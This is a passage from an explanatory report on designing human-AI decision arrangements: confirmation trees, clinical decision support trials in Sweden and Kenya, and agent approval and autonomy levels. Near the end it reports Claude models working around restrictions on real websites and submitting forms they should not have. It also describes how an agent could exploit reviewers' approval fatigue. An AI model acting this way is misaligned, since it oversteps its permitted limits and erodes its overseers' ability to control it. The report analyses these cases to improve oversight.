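The tree works better with a more accurate tiebreaker. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. For people in the bottom third, the tree beat advice by 17 points when the tiebreaker came from the top third, but lost by 1 point when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors and an AI judge every case, and have senior doctors decide only the cases where the two disagree.

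All of this comes from re-analysing old answers, and nobody in those datasets knew they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that every case she receives is disputed, so she might look harder or start guessing which answer came from the AI. The comparison also uses more human time for the tree than for advice. A person with advice might do better too if she could ask a colleague about a third of her cases.

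### Independent errors and shared errors

A short calculation shows what the tree can achieve at best. Let $h$ again be the probability that a person is right and $p$ the probability that the AI is right, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person agrees with that one:

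$$\text{accuracy} = hp + h(1-p)h + (1-h)ph.$$

With people at 0.75 and the AI at 0.80, this is $0.60 + 0.1125 + 0.15 = 0.8625$. The first person and the AI disagree, and so need a tiebreak, with probability

$$1 - hp - (1-h)(1-p) = 1 - 0.60 - 0.05 = 0.35.$$

For comparison, suppose a person who receives advice accepts and rejects it at the pooled rates above. In the vote, a third person takes part only if the first two disagree.

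| Arrangement | Accuracy | People needed per case, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 1 |
| One person with advice | 78.8% | 1 |
| AI alone | 80% | 0 |
| Vote of up to three people | 84.4% | 2.4 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 86.25% | 1.35 |

The tree's answer is always the majority view of two people and an AI, so its accuracy can also be written as

$$h^2 + 2h(1-h)p.$$

The tree gives the right answer when both people are right, or when they split and the AI is right. The AI should decide alone if it is more accurate than two people are when they agree. Two people who are each right 75% of the time are right in 90% of the cases where they agree, so an AI that is right more than 90% of the time would do better without them. If the AI is right 95% of the time, for example, using the tree would lower accuracy to 91.9%.

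Real errors are not independent. Suppose some cases are so misleading that the people and the AI all get them wrong, while the overall accuracies stay at 75% and 80%.

| Cases that everyone gets wrong | Accuracy of the tree | Tiebreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.25% | 35% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 22% |
| 20% | 79.7% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the tree does slightly worse than the AI alone. There are hardly any disagreements, so the second person rarely gets to correct a mistake. A low tiebreak rate can mean that everyone is making the same mistakes, even though it looks like a sign that the arrangement is working well.

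The overlap was large enough to matter in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which used six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasts of world events and criminal rearrests. The tree beat a vote of up to three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets. On accuracy alone, an organisation would have had reason to choose the tree over the AI only if it needed a person behind every decision, in which case it would have gained a lot compared with using people alone.

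### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

A radiologist who sees an AI's score before she opens the image may look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to record her own reading first, she forms an independent view, but she may then defend it, and recording it takes time. Without that record, though, the clinic can't easily tell whether the AI's advice changes her reading.

There is no good evidence on whether decisions are more accurate when people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies gave their own answer first, and those who failed to benefit from the AI mainly relied on it too little. In the 2023 mammography experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell when the AI's suggestions were wrong, which suggests they relied on it too much. These results fit the idea that early advice sways people and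 that they resist late advice, but the studies also differed in their tasks, their AI systems and how often the AI was wrong. An organisation could settle the question for its own staff by randomly assigning the order.

Advice can also come too late to be useful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. Penda considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. The software now checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next.

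Even then, the tool's comments sometimes arrived too late. When many clinicians used it at once, it slowed down so much that engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also tended to write up visits later, when patients might already have gone to collect their medicine, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

### Always, on request or only sometimes

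The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave advice when clinicians pressed a button and chose a topic. They used it in only about 60% of visits. People also tend to ask for help when they have doubts, so a clinician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to press the button.

The second version checks every visit and mostly alerts the clinician only when it finds a problem. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until she acknowledges it. She can then change her decision or keep it. Early on, the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's medical history, so Penda relaxed that rule to keep clinicians from starting to ignore alerts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, still triggered a red alert.

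The green tick saved clinicians from waiting to see whether an alert was coming. But the AI has only the information they type in, so if they overlook a symptom, the tick may appear beside a wrong diagnosis and make them more confident in it.

An AI could also stay silent on some cases even when it has an opinion. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to this. The 455 participants, recruited online, each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they picked an answer, saw a message from the AI and could then change their answer. In one group, the AI gave advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and it displayed "No advice available" for two of the middle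 decisions. The software actually chose those two at random, so any change in behaviour could not come from better advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer.

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

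Withholding advice made the self-rated experts more willing to take it later. Everyone else became less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of participants was statistically significant. How people responded depended on how good they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it.

Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance among self-rated experts more than it increased acceptance. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view, which these participants rated at 2.6 out of 5 with constant advice and 2.1 without it. However, they estimate that reduced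 effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, compared with a raw difference of 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

The result comes from 115 self-rated experts who each made two measured decisions, so it needs repeating, ideally with professionals. These experts gave more right answers at the end, but the advice in the experiment was always sound. If an AI is sometimes wrong, people who accept more of its advice will also accept more of its mistakes. A hospital whose experienced doctors have stopped reading AI advice has a good reason to try showing them less of it. A service for beginners doesn't have that reason, and showing less advice might make its users less willing to listen.

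### Verdicts, explanations and shortlists

A verdict such as "malignant" gives a doctor nothing to check. A probability also shows the AI's confidence, though the figure needn't be very precise. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people did as well with three broad levels as with exact percentages.

Explanations are supposed to help people recognise when the AI is wrong. Four of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* included explained advice, such as highlighted words or a marked region of a skin image, in 16 versions with more than 50,000 further judgements. Berger and colleagues found that the tree was still more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three were all on hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely more accurate than chance and so made poor tiebreakers. For expert dermatologists,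 explained advice was no better than plain advice, while the tree would have raised accuracy by 3 points.

Information that helps a person think may be more useful than an explanation of a recommendation she didn't ask for. One of Sivaraman and colleagues' interfaces for sepsis care lets the doctor choose a treatment plan, then shows the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan. The doctors valued such information most when it concerned decisions that doctors handle differently, fitted what they were trying to do at the time and was new to them. Conventional tools often don't provide new information because they are most accurate on straightforward cases, where an intensive care doctor needs the least help. These findings come from interviews and think-aloud sessions with doctors, so they concern what doctors find useful and can't show whether patients would do better.

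A shortlist avoids the problem of trust in a different way. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire by choosing one burning square at a time. An AI scored each possible move from 0 to 1, and the screen greyed out the poor ones. Apart from a small random element, a move stayed on the list if

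$$\text{score of the move} \ge \text{score of the best move} - \varepsilon.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the shortlist contains only the AI's top-ranked move, so the AI in effect decides, and when $\varepsilon$ is 1, the player may choose any move. Players with a shortlist scored about 30% higher than players without one. They also scored over 2% higher than the AI playing alone, even though the AI was much better than unaided players.

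The players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because they could not choose a greyed-out move. The designer makes that judgement for them by testing different values of $\varepsilon$. This works only if the good options stay on the list. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time by herself, and a shortlist contains the right answer 95% of the time. She has to pick correctly from 79% of the lists that contain the right answer to do as well as she does alone.

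Conformal prediction, which turns an AI's scores into a set of plausible answers, lets a designer control how often the set omits the right answer. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend this to teams in which several experts choose from the same set. In simulations with people's real labels for everyday images, they got better results by counting only some experts' answers for each image, leaving out anyone whose first guess was not in the set. However, an excluded expert's first guess might have been right, and a set that nobody can overrule would fit poorly with the EU's rules on high-risk systems, which require that an overseer be able to disregard the output.

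### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, which combined AI advice with a rule for deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

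With AI support, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared after a normal result, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
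| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and took 44% less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Few changes to medical practice improve detection and save so much labour without causing more false alarms.

The first row of the table shows the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the reduction is uncertain. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and it only just succeeded. The improvement in the second row is statistically significant.

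Based on the percentages in the table and the number of interval cancers, screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years (82 compared with 93). Some of the other extra cancers would probably have come to light later, in which case finding them early may have helped. Some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is consistent with either explanation.

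MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from advice, because the software both assigned readings and gave radiologists marks and scores. The saving in labour clearly came from how it assigned readings. If the 44% saving refers to the number of readings, about 12% of the women had a second radiologist. The extra cancers are more likely to have been found because of the marks and scores, since radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings. In PRAIM, which was not randomised, radiologists also found more cancers when they used AI support.

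### AI Consult in Kenya

Two studies tested AI Consult, which gives clinicians advice but leaves the decisions to them. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and treat patients of all ages, often with no senior doctor to ask.

In the first study, from January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these, chosen at random, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

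The gains depended on a lot of management. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. The software also ran invisibly on the notes of clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. In the first month, the clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda then sent colleagues to coach them, praised those who used the tool well and showed each clinician how they ranked. Unresolved alerts fell substantially and the benefits grew.

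Over the study, the share of AI-assisted visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, but the clinicians may also have been learning what to write to avoid an alert. The main result has a similar weakness, because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes and the physicians judged visits by those notes. Patients' own reports are a better test, and they differed little between the groups. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

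Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. The officers were randomly assigned to an AI group or a comparison group, and had no additional incentives to follow the AI's advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group.

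The notes were clearly better when clinicians had used AI Consult, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) has this result in its headline, but the evidence again comes from written records. Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents.

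Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. This review is the best evidence here on how clinicians treat good and bad advice in real visits. The experts considered 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Reviewers who read the notes afterwards may not know why a clinician departed from the advice, for example because the patient could not afford a test. Even so, underreliance seems to have been the main problem in these clinics, as it was in most of the datasets Berger and colleagues studied.

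### Why the results differ

The outcome measured in the Swedish trial depends much more on the AI than the outcome measured in the Kenyan trial. Whether screening finds a cancer depends largely on whether someone notices it in the image. In primary care, most patients get better whatever the clinician does. If treatment errors caused half of the treatment failures and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.87%. A trial would need about 176,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000.

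Measuring outcomes at 14 days also misses some of the most valuable advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whom Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, referred to a specialist for a possible heart defect, which the specialist confirmed. Njeri credits AI Consult and believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. A missed heart defect might not have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, so the trial could have counted the visit as a success either way.

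The form of the advice also matters. A radiologist can examine a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, and a red alert about a missing temperature is equally easy to check. But a language model's view of a difficult diagnosis may take a long time to verify, and a doctor who can't verify it has to rely on how much she trusts the model. This may be one reason a language model helped physicians so little in the 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, even though it scored much higher by itself.

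Finally, the studies differed in how hard management pushed people to use the advice. Penda coached its clinicians to use AI Consult, so its first study tested the tool together with a campaign to promote it. Coaching makes sense when clinicians underuse advice that is nearly always good. But if the advice got worse, for instance after a software update, the same coaching would encourage them to follow bad advice.

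### When advice is the better choice

AI advice makes the most sense when the AI isn't good enough or isn't allowed to decide alone, and nobody else is available. For example, a clinical officer on a night shift can't use a confirmation tree because she has no colleague to break a tie. An AI can still help her by pointing out a missed symptom or an unsafe dose, and she can reject an alert that doesn't fit the patient.

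She also needs to know something the AI doesn't, or be able to check its advice quickly. Otherwise, giving her the final say adds little except the risk that she will overrule a correct answer. Where the law permits it, selective automation would probably do better on the cases the AI handles well and leave her more time for the rest.

Independent readings are usually the more attractive option where two people already judge every case. A screening programme with two radiologists per mammogram could have one radiologist and an AI read every mammogram, and use the second radiologist only to settle disagreements. At the tiebreak rate in the worked example, this would cut human readings from 200 to 135 per 100 women. The programme could still show the AI's marks to the second radiologist, but only after she has recorded her own answer. If she often changed her answer and was usually right to,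 the programme would have evidence from its own staff that advice is worth adding.

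## AI agents that act and ask for approval

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. It may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, whereas a radiologist who sees an AI's score makes one decision about one mammogram. Each action can have its own configuration, so a company that uses an agent has to decide which actions the agent takes alone, which it only proposes and which wait for a person.

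Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A reviewer who stops 80% of the mistakes raises that to 82%, and one who stops 20% raises it only to 45%. Real agents do better than this calculation predicts, because many mistakes show up at the next step, such as when a test fails, and the agent can try again. Human review is therefore most useful on steps whose mistakes can't be repaired later.

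### Fixing a double charge

Imagine an online shop whose software charges some customers twice. A developer asks a coding agent to find the fault and fix it.

| Action | Arrangement | Can someone undo it? | Whom can a mistake reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and error logs | The agent acts alone | There is nothing to undo | Nobody, if the agent can't send data out |
| Edit and test a private copy of the code | The agent acts alone | Yes, in seconds | Nobody |
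| Choose a design for the fix | The agent proposes, the developer comments | Easily now, less easily later | Whoever maintains the code |
| Delete the duplicate records | The agent waits for approval | Only with a backup | The customers charged twice |
| Release the new version | A person does it | The code yes, the charges only slowly | Every customer |

An agent that asked permission to read each of 80 files would waste the developer's morning. But files can contain passwords or card details, and an agent that can also send messages could pass them on. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that actions that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. The shop should let the agent read freely only where it cannot send out what it reads.

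The developer can comment on the design before the agent writes the code, because one design choice determines dozens of later edits. For example, the agent might propose refusing any second charge for the same amount within a minute. The developer knows that customers sometimes buy two identical gift cards, so she suggests giving each order a unique number instead. Commenting takes her a minute at this stage, but the same change could mean starting again once the agent has written the code.

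Deleting records is the first action that could do lasting damage. When the agent asks for approval, it should tell the developer how many records it would delete, how it selected them and whether a backup exists, because the command alone gives her little to check. The shop could also change the action instead of the configuration, so that the agent only hides the records and other software deletes them after 30 days. A mistake would then be easy to reverse, and approval would matter much less.

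A release reaches every customer within minutes. The developer can restore the old version, but she can't quickly return money that a faulty new one has taken from thousands of people. She may also know that a sale starts tonight. Releasing to 1% of customers first would limit how many people a fault affects, and the shop might eventually let the agent make that first release alone.

The earlier threshold for review gives the same answers. Let $w$ be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, $k$ the share of wrong actions that the person stops, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $c$ the cost of asking. If she rarely blocks a good action, asking pays when

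$$w\,k\,L > c.$$

Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, the developer stops half of those, and each approval takes a minute of her time, which costs $1. Approval is worthwhile only for actions where a mistake would cost more than $200. A bad edit to a private copy costs far less, but deleting customer records without a backup could cost far more.

### Five roles for the user

Most writing on agents assigns a level of autonomy to the whole agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels according to the user's role.

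| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct all the work, calling on the agent when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with feedback | Give preferences and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, resolve failures and sign off on consequential actions |
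| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Their example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model and its tools stay the same at every level. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside another, and the names used in the two are easy to confuse. The "consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale is the user whom the agent consults, while in the other scale it is an AI that a person calls in.

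Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is and how many tools it has. An agent that can use only a calculator could run all day unsupervised, while one that can browse the web and run code could ask for approval before every step. On this view, a more capable model is not in itself a reason to ask for approval less often.

The test they propose blurs that distinction. An agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a person until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. An agent that reaches the threshold without help counts as level 5. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability. An agent that fixes 95% of faults and destroys data in the other 5% could pass a 90% threshold, but it should not be run at level 5.

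A single level also fits the online shop badly, because its developer is roughly an observer while the agent reads, a consultant on the design, an approver for the deletion and an operator for the release. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. When an agent works at several levels, as this one does, a company would do better to set controls for each type of action than for the agent's average level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) divides authority more finely, separating the authority to start a task, break it up, carry it out and change the collaboration itself. Authority to change the collaboration needs particular care, because an agent that can change its own permissions can change all the others in the table.

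### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. This definition is based on what the software controls, not on the user's role.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research and listed the benefits and risks of agents for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. The models behind agents make mistakes, and those mistakes cascade when one action builds on another. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can run and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. Risks to privacy, security and safety therefore grow as people give up control, and the review found no clear benefit in giving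 up all of it. Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

Some supporters of full autonomy argue that it would help researchers understand human intelligence or offset human error. Others expect a future general AI to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over such an AI. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggest two possible exceptions. One is work where a user's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse, as happened when people overruled a confident AI in the fact-checking experiment. The other is a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

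The two sides disagree less than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests, since an agent confined to a closed environment still works within limits that somebody set. The missile alarm is a good reason to keep a person in charge of an irreversible act with enormous reach, but not to require approval for each edit to a test file. Their case is strongest against removing people's ability to stop an agent, because an off switch, which even level 5 includes, has almost no downside when nobody needs it.

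### What users do as they gain experience

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026 on the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action manually, though they can switch to automatic approval.

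According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% for people with about ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

These trends are compatible. A user who reviews every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has little reason to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. Experienced users seem to be moving from the first role (in the loop) to the second (on the loop). The trends don't show whether they supervise better. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up after ten, and they may set harder tasks. A user may also interrupt because she changed her mind rather than because she caught a mistake.

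The agent starts some of these exchanges itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* presents this as the study's main result. Such questions can prevent a lot of wasted work, but asking which of two designs the user prefers is different from asking before a dangerous action. An agent that is confident also has no reason to ask, even when it is wrong.

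Most stretches of work are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true of the average task, but users may still be right to hold back, since they are the ones harmed when a rare disaster happens.

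### When approval becomes a habit

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, just as a loan officer who nearly always follows an accurate score isn't necessarily careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

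Anthropic reports that average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week. If the agent asked for approval once a minute, a user would face 1,200 requests a week, and spending 30 seconds on each would take ten hours. Few people will keep reviewing requests that carefully when the agent is almost always right.

As the developer's attention fades, $k$ falls. When she stopped half of the wrong actions, asking for her approval was justified if a mistake would cost more than $200. If she stops only 5%, that threshold rises to $2,000. Requests about harmless actions tire her, which makes her less likely to stop dangerous ones. The company ends up with a log of 1,200 approvals in her name but little real review. Feng and colleagues add that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this inattention to win approval for increasingly risky actions.

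The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask only about risky actions. In the double-charge job, a developer might then face two requests instead of 200. Someone has to define the risky actions beforehand, by what they do and what they affect. The rule might cover any deletion of customer data, any payment and any message to an outsider. Letting the agent decide is less safe because, as Feng and colleagues point out, it may be hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential.

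The developer can review reversible work in batches. The agent makes 60 edits to its private copy, and she reads the combined result once, before the release. She can then see how the edits fit together, which she could hardly judge from a single edit. The batch has to be small enough to read, because she may approve 3,000 changed lines as quickly as she would a permission request.

Automated checks can take over much of the rest. A sandbox isolates the agent so that a dangerous action has nothing to damage, although Anthropic describes this as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic's auto mode is an automated alternative to constant approval requests. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a checker stops 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. If the checker passes the actions it stops to a person, much as a trained router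 defers difficult cases, she sees about 118 actions, 18 of them harmful. She has much more reason to look closely at each request when 15% are harmful than when 0.2% are, as they would be without the checker.

The other two harmful actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. A checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the same things. Backups and spending limits don't depend on a model's judgement, so they are better protection against the worst outcomes.

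### Agents at the leading AI companies

Even the companies that build agents have handed over only part of their own work to them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on that model, concludes that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of that work.

Agents need much more supervision on some tasks than on others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An engineer could reasonably let an agent watch a training run and call her when something looks wrong, but still read every change it makes to the inference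 code herself.

Success rates don't measure whether an agent stays within its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted a form they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

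These cases point to a weakness in Feng and colleagues' level 4, where the agent turns to the user when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. A more capable agent resolves more obstacles, including restrictions that somebody put there on purpose, so it asks less often. An approval rule that depends on the agent getting stuck will therefore work worst with the most capable agents. The surrounding software has to hold an action until a person approves it or block it altogether, as Anthropic did by removing live web access. Blocking is more reliable, but tests run without the live web are a poorer guide to how an agent will behave on it.

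## Checking the arrangement in use and changing it

Anthropic changed a configuration by cutting its evaluations off from the live web because of what it found in records of its models' actions. Anyone who uses AI to make decisions needs similar records, since a test before launch covers only the people, software and cases involved at the time. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends monitoring AI systems in production, tracking how human-AI configurations perform, and involving assessors who did not build the system. It leaves the choice of measures to each organisation.

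### What to record and what to check

For every claim, a benefits agency should keep:

- the AI's output, with its confidence and the version of the software;
- the person's first judgement, if she made one before seeing that output;
- the final decision;
- how long she had the claim open;
- what happened later, such as an appeal or a correction.

Since many wrong decisions never lead to an appeal, the agency also has to go looking for errors.

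For claims that the AI decides alone, it can give a random sample to caseworkers who don't see the AI's answer. The sample can include extra cases of the kind that does most harm, as long as the agency corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the AI approves 8,000 claims and refuses 1,000, and caseworkers check 150 of each. They find 3 wrong approvals (2%) and 15 wrong refusals (10%). The plain average of 6% would be misleading, because refusals make up half the sample but only a ninth of the claims. Weighted properly, the error rate is

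$$\frac{8{,}000 \times 0.02 + 1{,}000 \times 0.10}{9{,}000} = 2.9\%.$$

For claims that people review, the agency can insert test cases in which it knows the right answer and the AI's answer is wrong. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The tests have to be rare, since reviewers who meet an error in every fifth claim will look harder than usual. Giving each of 50 reviewers two tests a month would produce 100 results, enough for a rough estimate of the share of errors the team catches. The tests also have to be as hard to spot as real errors and spread over the whole shift. In a study by Mou and colleagues, nine people labelling everyday images passed the built-in attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

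On another random sample, perhaps 5% of claims, the software can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Suppose reviewers agree with the AI on 98% of claims when they see its answer and on 86% when they don't. Seeing the answer changes their decision on about 12 claims in 100, and checking those claims will show whether the changes are improvements. The sample also shows how well reviewers still do without help. Claimants lose nothing, because the reviewer can revise her decision after seeing the AI's answer.

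### Reading the override rate

An override is a decision that departs from the AI's output. The share of such decisions is the easiest figure to collect, but very little can be learned from it alone. The table shows four imaginary offices that each review 1,000 yes-or-no claims.

| Office | AI errors | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
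| North | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| South | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| East | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| West | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

North and South both override the AI on 4% of claims. North's reviewers raise the number of errors from 50 to 70, so claimants would be better off if nobody reviewed the AI's answers, whereas South's reviewers remove 20 errors. East and West both override 0.5% of claims. East's reviewers miss nine out of ten errors, while West has a much better AI and its reviewers catch every error it makes. A manager who saw only the override rates might wrongly praise North's reviewers for being vigilant and tell West's to be more careful.

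Campagner and colleagues' condition is that reviewers improve on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are right. The agency can therefore judge North's reviewers by finding the right answer for only the 40 claims they overrode. Whoever decides the right answers should not know which answer came from the AI. If only 10 of the 40 overrides were right, that would be strong evidence of a problem, because a team whose overrides were as likely to be right as wrong would do that badly about once in 900 tries. The check is of almost no use for judging an individual, because a reviewer who got one of four overrides right could easily have been unlucky.

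The agency can't tell from the 40 overrides how many errors the reviewers missed. To estimate that, it has to sample the 960 claims on which they accepted the AI's answer. If it checks 200 and finds 8 errors, its best estimate is about 38 missed errors, though the true number could be from 17 to 74.

Counting errors also ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose each of North's 10 corrections restored $900 to someone whom the AI had wrongly refused, and each of the 30 spoiled answers led to an overpayment of $20. The reviewers then prevented $9,000 of harm and caused $600, so the agency should keep the reviewers despite the extra errors.

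### Cigna's bulk denials

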